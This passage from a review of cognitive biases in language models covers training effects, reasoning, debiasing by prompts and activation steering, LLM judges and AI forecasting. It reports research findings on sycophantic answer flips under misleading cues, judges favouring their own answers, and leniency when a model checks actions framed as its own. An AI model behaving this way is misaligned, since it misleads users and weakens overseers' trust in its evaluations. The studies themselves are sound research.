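| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
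| Mistral 7B, after instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

All but two of the changes from the pretrained model were statistically significant. The third bias, the decoy effect, gave mixed results. T5 and Mistral are better evidence than GPT-3, because the GPT-3 versions may differ in more than their post-training and OpenAI never published the details.

A score near zero in a pretrained model doesn't always mean good judgment. A model that picks options by position, regardless of what they say, would also score zero, and the pretrained GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time in the decoy test. As the GPT models became more accurate at logic, their belief bias also rose, at least until GPT-4. The pretrained Mistral scored 0.03 on the certainty effect when it saw only the question, but 0.31 when the prompt began with a few unrelated questions and answers to show the format, about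 the same as the tuned version's 0.29. Apparently, Mistral already had this bias and instruction tuning made it visible. The other pretrained models still scored low with examples, so this doesn't explain every low score.

### Swapping the training data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They finetuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo's developers had originally used Tulu-2, and T5's had used Flan. The researchers trained each combination three times because chance features of a training run, such as the order of the examples, also affect the result. They then scored every version on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues.

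A model's 32 scores can be treated as a point in space, so that models with similar biases lie close together. Models with the same pretraining were on average 1.183 apart, about 11% closer than models with different pretraining (1.327). Models with the same instruction data were on average 1.235 apart, about 4% closer than models with different instruction data (1.282). Models that other people had made by tuning Llama 2 and Mistral on two shared datasets also grouped by pretraining.

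Pretraining clearly mattered more than instruction data here, but neither grouping was tight. On a standard clustering score, where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no grouping, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. The two base models also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here covers more than their training text. The experiment swapped only instruction data and didn't include training on human ratings, which greatly raised the certainty effect in GPT-3.

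The two studies can both be right, because one measured how strong the biases were and the other measured which models had similar ones. Suppose pretraining leaves model A with a framing score of 0.05 and an anchoring score of 0.01, and leaves model B with the reverse. If post-training multiplies every score by five, both models become much more biased, but A still leans towards framing and B towards anchoring. Tuning doesn't always just scale a bias, though. OLMo's belief bias on valid arguments went from 0.04 before tuning to −0.32 after it, so it changed sign as well as growing. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a "latent" bias that tuning then brings out, but they infer this from the tuned models rather than observing it directly.

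### Misleading hints and favourite answers

Post-training looks like the main cause of one family of biases. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue might be a user's remark that C is the answer, a true but irrelevant fact, or a fake earlier answer from the model. They counted a "flip" when a model answered correctly without the cue but, with the cue, gave the wrong answer it suggested.

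Across all the questions, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B flipped its answer 11 times and the post-trained version about 5,950 times. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. Raw counts exaggerate the contrast if a pretrained model gets fewer questions right without the cue. But OLMo 2's flip rate on the questions it did get right without the cue also rose, from 5.3% to 57.7%, in the first stage of post-training. This fits Cheung and colleagues' finding that only the chatbot version of Llama was biased towards inaction.

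The exception was Qwen2.5 7B, which flipped about 5,580 times before post-training and 3,680 times after. Qwen's developers had used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test whether this caused the difference, but it is a plausible explanation. If it is correct, the two sources of bias will become harder to tell apart as more pretraining text comes from chatbots.

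Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied the third source of bias, the form of the prompt, in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*. They asked models for arbitrary choices, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They then asked for the same choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias towards one answer deep if it persisted in these situations and shallow if it didn't. A model tuned from OLMo 3 nearly always chose the monarch butterfly in both cases. It gave 42 as its random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but 13% of the time in the everyday situations.

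The method shows when habits such as having a favourite butterfly form, although such a preference isn't an error of judgment. In OLMo 3, the share of prompts with a deep favourite rose from 9.8% after pretraining to 12.6% at the end of post-training, while the share with a shallow favourite rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. On average across four post-trained models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, only about a quarter of the favourites were deep. If judgment biases behave similarly, a test with a single wording will often measure the effect of that wording, which would help explain why framing experiments disagree so much.

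Further training on varied answers removed about 42% of the deep habits and 41% of the shallow ones. Vo and colleagues also conclude that deep habits are harder to remove, because the training cut them by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3, but there were fewer deep habits to start with. The results for a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) support their conclusion better, since the rewrite removed 15% of the deep habits and 23% of the shallow ones.

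### The dual-process prediction

Many psychologists explain human biases with a dual-process theory. Fast, automatic thinking (System 1) suggests an answer, and slow, effortful thinking (System 2) may then correct it. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs one dollar more than the ball. The first answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents. Checking shows that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

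Dual-process theories don't all imply that longer reasoning reduces bias, even if a reasoning model's written working plays the role of System 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a version that the psychologist Jonathan Evans developed in the 1980s, in which a fast process first selects which information gets attention, and analysis then works only on that selection. People are often unaware that the selection was biased. On this account, a longer analysis could reach the same biased answer with better arguments for it. Critics also warn against treating the two systems as separate parts of the mind, and the parallel with a language model is even looser.

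### Kraishan's test of longer reasoning

Kraishan designed the October 2026 study to test the prediction directly. The seven models came from four families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and Qwen3 with and without thinking. The 30 vignettes covered six biases, with five for each. Kraishan asked the reasoning models to use at most 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of thinking (a token is a word or part of a word). Each of the 19 combinations of model and limit received 65 prompts ten times, for 12,350 calls in total.

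The reasoning models were not reliably less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their bias scores, ignoring direction, were 0.031 higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). The interval includes zero, so reasoning may have made no difference, and any reduction in bias on questions like these was probably small. These unsigned scores also include some noise, even with ten answers per version.

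The thinking limits often didn't work as intended. Claude kept to them but averaged only 620 tokens even when it could use 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the limits and averaged over 1,000 tokens even when the request was for none. Kraishan had logged the tokens each model actually used, and so could fit a line for each model:

size of bias = a + b × log₂(tokens + 1)

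Here b is the change in bias each time the amount of thinking roughly doubles. For Claude, b was +0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero and amounts to an increase of about 0.03 between no thinking and 620 tokens. No model's bias fell reliably with more thinking. But only Claude's runs covered a real range, from no thinking to several hundred tokens, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any vignette, so the study doesn't show what very long reasoning would do.

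| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | .256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | .256 |

Confirmation bias means favouring evidence for what one already believes, and availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans, and it did so in all seven models. Framing, escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion went in the opposite direction in all seven. Of these four reversals, only framing passed the strict test, which treats each bias as five observations and corrects for testing six biases at once.

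Kraishan suggests that the loss aversion result is to be expected from a model that picks the option worth more on average. If so, the result points to a flaw in the test more than a bias in the models. Such a model would give the same answer to equivalent questions, so a large score would mean that the two versions weren't equivalent. Loss aversion had the largest score of the six, so it also strongly affects the overall comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

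### Where reasoning does seem to help

Other studies, including the SynAnchors experiments by Huang and colleagues, found less anchoring in reasoning models. But those experiments didn't compare each reasoning model with a non-reasoning version of itself, so the difference may not come from reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are much larger than most of the models they outperformed, and GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, came close to them. The framing results of Knipper and colleagues are also hard to attribute to reasoning. The reasoning model QwQ-32B avoided the biased answer 84.5% of the time, but Phi-4, which has no special reasoning training, did so 82.2% of the time.

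Whether reasoning reduces anchoring probably also depends on the kind of question. A model estimating the number of fjords in Norway can recall facts about the country's coast, but it has no facts to recall about an invented manager's budget. This fits Bose's finding that one reasoning model copied anchors only for invented quantities. Reasoning may therefore reduce anchoring mainly by helping the model recall relevant facts, which would reconcile the SynAnchors results with Kraishan's. Testing this would require giving one model both kinds of question with its reasoning switched on and off.

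Reasoning can also change which influences affect a model. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had 3,600 AI agents, built on six models, choose six products each in a simulated online grocery store. Some saw a preselected default and others saw a social cue. With high reasoning, the agents followed defaults less but social cues more. The drop in following defaults was concentrated in each company's flagship model, while the rise in following social cues was concentrated in its smaller one.

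In other tests, reasoning made bias worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly four small models favoured an option because of its position, where zero means no preference. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to explain its reasoning before answering raised its estimate from 0.17 to 2.63. The estimates for two other models also rose sharply, and Qwen3 8B went from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger preference in the opposite direction. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes gpt-oss-20b moving from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005 as it reasoned, without learning anything new. With more reasoning, the wrong answer tended to appear earlier in the model's reasoning, and the model often invented details to support it. This resembles Evans's account, in which analysis builds on whatever came to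 mind first.

### Changing the prompt

Kraishan tried to reduce anchoring by having models restate every number in the prompt before answering. The anchoring score fell on all five items, but by an average of only 0.015, about 9% of the effect. Five of the seven models improved, and with so few items the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057).

Huang and colleagues tested several general instructions on two small models. The table gives the share of questions that counted as anchored.

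| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, two-step | Llama 3.1 8B, irrelevant number | Qwen2.5 7B, two-step | Qwen2.5 7B, irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Think carefully | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Revise the first answer | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Set a standard, then answer by it | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

Telling a model to think carefully did not help. Asking it to first set out a standard for a good answer halved two-step anchoring in Llama, but both models then did worse on tests with irrelevant numbers. Each test had 40 to 60 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

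More detailed prompts help with some biases. The gain of up to 14.9% that Knipper and colleagues reported was for availability bias. In one of their examples, a traveller who remembers a friend's story about an emergency landing has to choose between flying and driving. Their most detailed prompts added true information about the situation, which could outweigh a vivid story. But adding facts changes the question, so part of the gain comes from better evidence rather than better judgment. Adding detail also made models more likely to blame people's behaviour on their character.

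Role instructions reduce bias just as unevenly. In Bose's study, a sceptical personality eliminated conformity but only lowered the index for anchoring on invented quantities from 0.95 to 0.90. In Bini and colleagues' tests, telling models to think like a rational investor barely helped. A role seems to work when it amounts to an instruction about the behaviour being tested, such as disagreeing with others.

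*CogBias* compares how a debiasing warning affects four families of bias in GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Without the warning, the models chose the first option in opinion questions 77 to 79% of the time, when chance would give about 37%. The warning improved the score for this position bias by 40.5% and accuracy on questions that invite stereotypes by 5.9%. It made almost no difference to comparisons that depend on the order of presentation. On items testing judgment biases such as anchoring and sunk cost, it reduced accuracy by 4.4%, where an accurate answer is one that matches the model's answer to the control version.

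### Changing the model's activations

A more direct approach is to change a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The *CogBias* researchers recorded Llama's and Qwen's activations for prompts that encouraged a bias and for matching prompts that discouraged it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, which they subtracted while the model was answering:

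h′ = h − α × v

Here h is the activation at one layer and α is the strength of the change. At the best settings, the change reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. Llama lost less than one percentage point on 25 tests of general ability. Qwen lost 19.0 points when the researchers targeted judgment biases, 10.8 when they targeted the effects of presentation, and very little when they targeted the other two bias families.

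The gain also depends little on which direction is used. Random directions reduced bias too, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one family of biases worked about as well on another. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model and making it less responsive to the prompt in general, which would also explain the damage to Qwen's abilities. The researchers tried 93 combinations of layer and strength for each family and model, on 100 samples per family, and picking the best of so many tends to overstate the gain.

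Gupta and colleagues got a smaller but more convincing effect with the same technique. In five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, subtracting the direction for a misleading cue corrected 7 to 20% of the errors that the cue had caused, while subtracting random directions corrected under 5%. The models kept at least 90% of their correct answers. But these models answered with only a single letter. In a pilot test with written reasoning, the direction was much weaker and mostly different, so the method may not carry over to reasoning models. It also requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

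## Language models as graders of other models' answers

Language models now grade much of other models' work, and some of the biases described so far affect their grades. Most LLM judges give an answer a lower score if they see that it scored badly in an earlier round. Judges also tend to prefer their own answers, even when no author is named. The order of the answers used to be the best-known problem, but it hardly affects the latest judges.

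### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. In rubric scoring, it rates one answer against written criteria such as accuracy and completeness. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use the verdicts to rank models, choose which answers a model should learn from in post-training, and decide whether a draft needs more work. People are too slow for much of this grading. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that its annotators took 12 minutes on average to compare two answers.

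Bias does more harm here than random error. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is

score = quality + b × f + noise

where f is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the bonus the judge gives for that feature. If two models, A and B, answer the same n questions, the difference between their average scores is

difference in quality + b × (share of A's answers that are long − share of B's) + average noise

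If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point per answer, the standard deviation of the last term is √(2/n), which is 0.45 for 10 questions and 0.04 for 1,000. The middle term doesn't shrink as questions are added. If b is 0.5, and 80% of A's answers are long but only 40% of B's are, A gains 0.2 points, which would put it ahead even if B were 0.1 points better. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all favor long answers.

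### Anchoring on an earlier score

When a judge rejects a draft, the software may include the score in the prompt for the next round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested whether the earlier score affects the new one. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 20 competent answers, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges then scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

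The baseline prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. A second condition added that the answer was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The answers were the same in every condition. Across 185,271 valid responses, seven of the eight judges gave reliably lower scores when they saw an earlier score than they did at baseline.

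| Judge | Change in score | Size of effect (d) | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | 0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | 0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | 0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | 0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | 0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | 0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (not reliable) | −0.01 | 0.02 | +4.2 |

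Claude's score fell the most, but its d is only moderate because its scores varied more. The last column matters most to anyone who uses the pass mark.

The judges weren't told that the earlier score was random, so a judge that took it for a genuine verdict had some reason to give it weight. The effect doesn't always look like ordinary anchoring. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt called the answer a revision, and to 4.36 when it included an earlier score. The average was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so the anchoring index within that range was close to zero. The judge may have treated any failing score as a sign that something was wrong with the answer. On a summarisation task, its score did follow the anchor, rising about 0.27 points for each additional point in the earlier score. All the earlier scores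 were failing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would pull grades up.

The researchers tried two remedies on the summarisation task. The score GPT-4.1 gave fell by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 when it had to reason through each criterion first, and 0.46 when a warning told it to disregard earlier scores. The warning removed the effect of the earlier score's size, but GPT-4.1 still graded differently when it saw an earlier score.

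The warning worked better on real data from a company that checks whether messages comply with its rules. The prompt included an earlier label instead of a score, and people had determined the correct labels. On 219 messages, a wrong earlier label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there. With step-by-step reasoning, the wrong label lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 62.6%. The test used one model and one company's data, so a warning is worth trying but may not work as well elsewhere.

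### Order, length and formatting

For other cues, the most current figures come from a comparison of 15 judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested two LLM judges from 2024, five from 2026, and eight typed decision models, which, like Jev, give a probability for each option without writing any text. The judges compared pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The researchers then added a cue that should make no difference and counted how many verdicts changed. Judges also change some verdicts when they simply see the same prompt again, so the measure is

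excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by asking again

The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 37, 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Padding added to the worse answer | 16, 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Padding added to the better answer | 7, 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
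| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13, 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7, 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| "Most people prefer the worse answer" | 15, 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
| Famous model named as author of the worse answer | 10, 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17, 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |

Order bias has nearly vanished from LLM judges but persists in typed decision models, even though every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Soumik (2026) also found almost none in *Judging the Judges*, where five slightly older LLM judges compared two identical answers. It is less clear whether people have this bias. Mikhailov and colleagues found in *PRIMEAPE* that human annotators preferred the first answer in 58 to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. But each pair received only one human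 judgment per criterion, so the first answers may simply have been better.

Ten of the twelve LLM judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer more often than human annotators did on the same pairs. But longer answers often contain more content, so preferring them isn't always a mistake. Padding is a cleaner test because it adds words without adding content. In the comparison by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, whereas the 2026 LLM judges marked it down. In Soumik's tests, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini 2.5 models preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete. Length bias therefore differs between judges, and a correction tuned on one may be wrong for another.

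Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer in Markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate at 53%. Two annotators are very few, but the gap is large for most of the judges, and their preference for Markdown would favour any model that formats its answers heavily.

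### Authority, tone and reported majorities

According to Lukassen and colleagues, a 2024 study by Guiming Chen and colleagues found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both human judges and language models. Newer model judges seem to penalize fake references instead. For typed decision models, an invented citation on the worse answer raised the typical model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, and one on the better answer lowered it to 41%. Four of the five LLM judges from 2026 also changed more verdicts when the citation was on the better answer, which suggests that they too mostly counted it against the answer.

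Judges may be right to distrust these citations, since one of the invented ones has Nelson Mandela commenting on a bird leaving its nest. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that only a test with real citations could show whether judges are wrong to mark them down. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered the typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, but a human grader might also mark down an answer that includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?", as one of the angry rewrites does.

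Being told which answer most people preferred barely affects the 2026 LLM judges, but it sways several decision models. Two of these, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the LLM judges. The claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6% of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26% of Perplexity Decider's and 27% of Clef's. Turning an LLM into a decision model can therefore add a bias the original hardly had.

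Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested how notes about majority opinion affect rubric scoring, using seven older or mid-sized judge models that scored answers from 1 to 10. A note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 1.56 points on average. A note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered them by about 0.46 points. Simple conformity can't explain both results. People do follow majorities, as Asch showed, but neither study gave people the prompts it gave the models.

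Across the seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points, much more than favourable cues raised them. Two kinds of favourable cue also lowered scores, and the rest raised them by at most 0.24 points.

Xu and colleagues also examined the internal activations of three of the judges. Each cue shifted the model's activations in a characteristic direction. Adding that direction while the judge read a clean answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the judge read an answer with the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, whereas in *CogBias* random directions worked almost as well as the learned ones. Xu and colleagues could also use the directions to predict which scores a cue would lower. On three benchmarks they had not used to find the directions, the predictions had an accuracy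 of 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that read only the text scored 0.63.

### Prestige and halo effects

In a halo effect, one impressive trait improves people's judgment of unrelated ones, as when a grader scores an answer higher because its author is famous. In the table above, naming a strong current model as the author of the worse answer had little effect on the 2026 LLM judges. Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 0.38 points when the prompt attributed an answer to GPT-2, an obsolete model, but barely changed it when the prompt named GPT-4.

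In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested the effect of prestige in legal cases on five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Liu adapted the vignettes from earlier research, which also supplied the human figures.

| Case | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation from a prestigious company, compared with an ordinary one | 3 times as much | 1.6 to 3.1 times |
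| Sentence for an embezzling doctor, compared with a receptionist | 8 months longer | 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
| Rated likelihood of a death sentence (1–10) when a defence expert is from Ohio State instead of Yale | 1.5 points higher | 0.1 to 0.6 higher |
| Moral rating of a student (1–9) after a classmate breaks her iPad | 0.5 points higher | 0.5 to 1.9 higher |

The first three rows suggest a weaker prestige effect in models, but only the expert witness row clearly shows a halo effect. The prestigious company and the doctor both fared worse in the human studies, whereas a halo effect should have helped them. There are also ordinary reasons to punish a doctor more for stealing from patients, or to make a richer company pay more.

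The last row shows the virtuous-victim effect, the tendency to see people as more moral after someone has harmed them. It averaged about 1.1 points in the models, roughly twice the human figure. Liu ran each prompt only about ten times and changed details of the original stories so that models wouldn't recognise them. Because people and models judged similar but not identical cases, the comparison can't establish that models amplify the effect.

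### Preference for one's own answers

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated the two by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight current models, two each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the authors' names hidden and the order shuffled. For each answer,

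self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. In simulated consultations with patients, the preference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

Since the names were hidden, the judges weren't simply responding to them. One explanation is that models favour text that is familiar to them. Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed this after finding that judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

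perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each successive token. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. A model writes by choosing tokens it considers likely, so its own answers usually have low perplexity for it. Answers from related models should also seem familiar, and in *PRIMEAPE*, nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model showed a preference for the judge's own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them.

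Familiarity can't be the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similarly low perplexity, using a ratio in which 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a medical one. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), one judge compared answers written in different languages. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only 9 to 16% of the variation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that changing the stated author shifted scores even when the material was identical, which familiarity can't explain. (A similar leniency appears when a model checks an action that the conversation presents as its own.)

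A model may also rate its own answers highly because it writes and grades by the same standards. If its standard for a medical answer is to list every side effect, it will write such answers and then rank them highly. If it has learned something false about a drug, it may repeat the error in its answer and miss it when grading. In both cases the grade is a poor check on the answer, even if the model would rate the same answer as highly had another model written it.

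### Which corrections work

Asking a judge to compare two answers in both orders removes order bias if one averages the probabilities. Let p be the probability that a judge without order bias would give to answer A, and let c be the bonus for coming first. The average is then

½ × [(p + c) + (p − c)] = p

Lukassen and colleagues report that this changed the accuracy of typed decision models by −0.2 to +3.8 points and doubled the cost. Many LLM judges give only a verdict, so a common alternative is to call a tie when the two verdicts disagree. Soumik tested this on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot answers, and on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive. The table shows percentage agreement with the benchmarks' reference verdicts.

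| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, both orders | MT-Bench, step by step | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
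| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 |

Judging the answers in both orders helped slightly on MT-Bench but hurt every judge on LLMBar, because it replaced correct verdicts with ties. Combining both orders with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement on MT-Bench to 69.5% for Claude and 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cut Llama's agreement on LLMBar to 53.5%. Step-by-step reasoning alone never lowered agreement on either benchmark, but it increased anchoring on an earlier score. A correction therefore needs testing against the bias it is meant to remove.

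Using several judges doesn't necessarily improve agreement with people. In *PRIMEAPE*, the best single judge scored 49.4 for agreement with people, while a majority vote of the five best judges scored 48.9 and a vote of all twelve scored 45.7. Voting can't remove errors that the judges share. Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts tended to mislead both LLM judges and decision models, with a correlation of 0.95.

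A panel of judges dilutes self-preference. If one of eight judges moves its own answer up by 1.22 places, the answer's average rank improves by 1.22/8, or about 0.15 places. Much of this advantage cancels out if every competing model is also a judge, but a model that is the only competitor on the panel keeps it. Excluding each judge's verdicts on its own answers avoids the problem, and also excluding its verdicts on answers from other models in its family is safer.

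Hiding irrelevant information is the easiest correction and prevents some biases altogether. For example, a judge can't anchor on an earlier score that isn't in the prompt. But hiding model names doesn't reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each answer, the judges' preference for their own answers fell by about 8%.

When a judge has to see what kind of system wrote an answer, it may help to have the judge write down its evidence before scoring. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small judge models pairs of summaries of the same document, with false labels for the kind of system that had written each one, and then revealed the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76 to 85% of their verdicts after the reveal. Asking them to reason by criteria made almost no difference. When they had to quote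 evidence for each criterion and then score using only those notes, they changed 5 to 22%.

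## Language models as forecasters

The best AI forecasting systems now predict real events about as well as expert human forecasters. But a good average score doesn't rule out bias, because overly optimistic forecasts can earn the same score as overly pessimistic ones. In the main test for optimism or pessimism, models often gave probabilities that contradicted one another, which is weaker evidence of human-like optimism than it first appears. Telling models to avoid bias has done little to improve their forecasts.

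### Current performance

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval in which professional forecasters and AI bots predict the same events. A bot is usually a language model combined with software that searches the news and averages several forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question.

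The scores use the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means giving that outcome about 1.22 times as much probability as the other side. The professionals led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026, so most of the gap closed within a year. The summer difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so one team could still be somewhat better. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

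The Forecasting Research Institute runs another benchmark, ForecastBench, which draws its questions from public data series and prediction markets. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still clearly ahead of the best model. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

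The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment is a superforecasting company and has an interest in the answer, but the institute also says the estimate becomes less reliable over time. FutureEval doesn't have this problem, because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

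On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price, which reflects the crowd's probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested 527 forecasters against that price and found that none of them, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it. Anchoring on the price is sensible here, since a system that copied it would do about as well as an expert. But the copied forecast would reflect the crowd's biases instead of the system's own, so these questions reveal little about a model's biases.

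The leading AI forecasters are mostly specialised systems. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, in August 2026. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the leading systems. Alexander adds that researchers still need to find out how well AI handles less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chances of a stock market crash.

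### Calibration and the direction of errors

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

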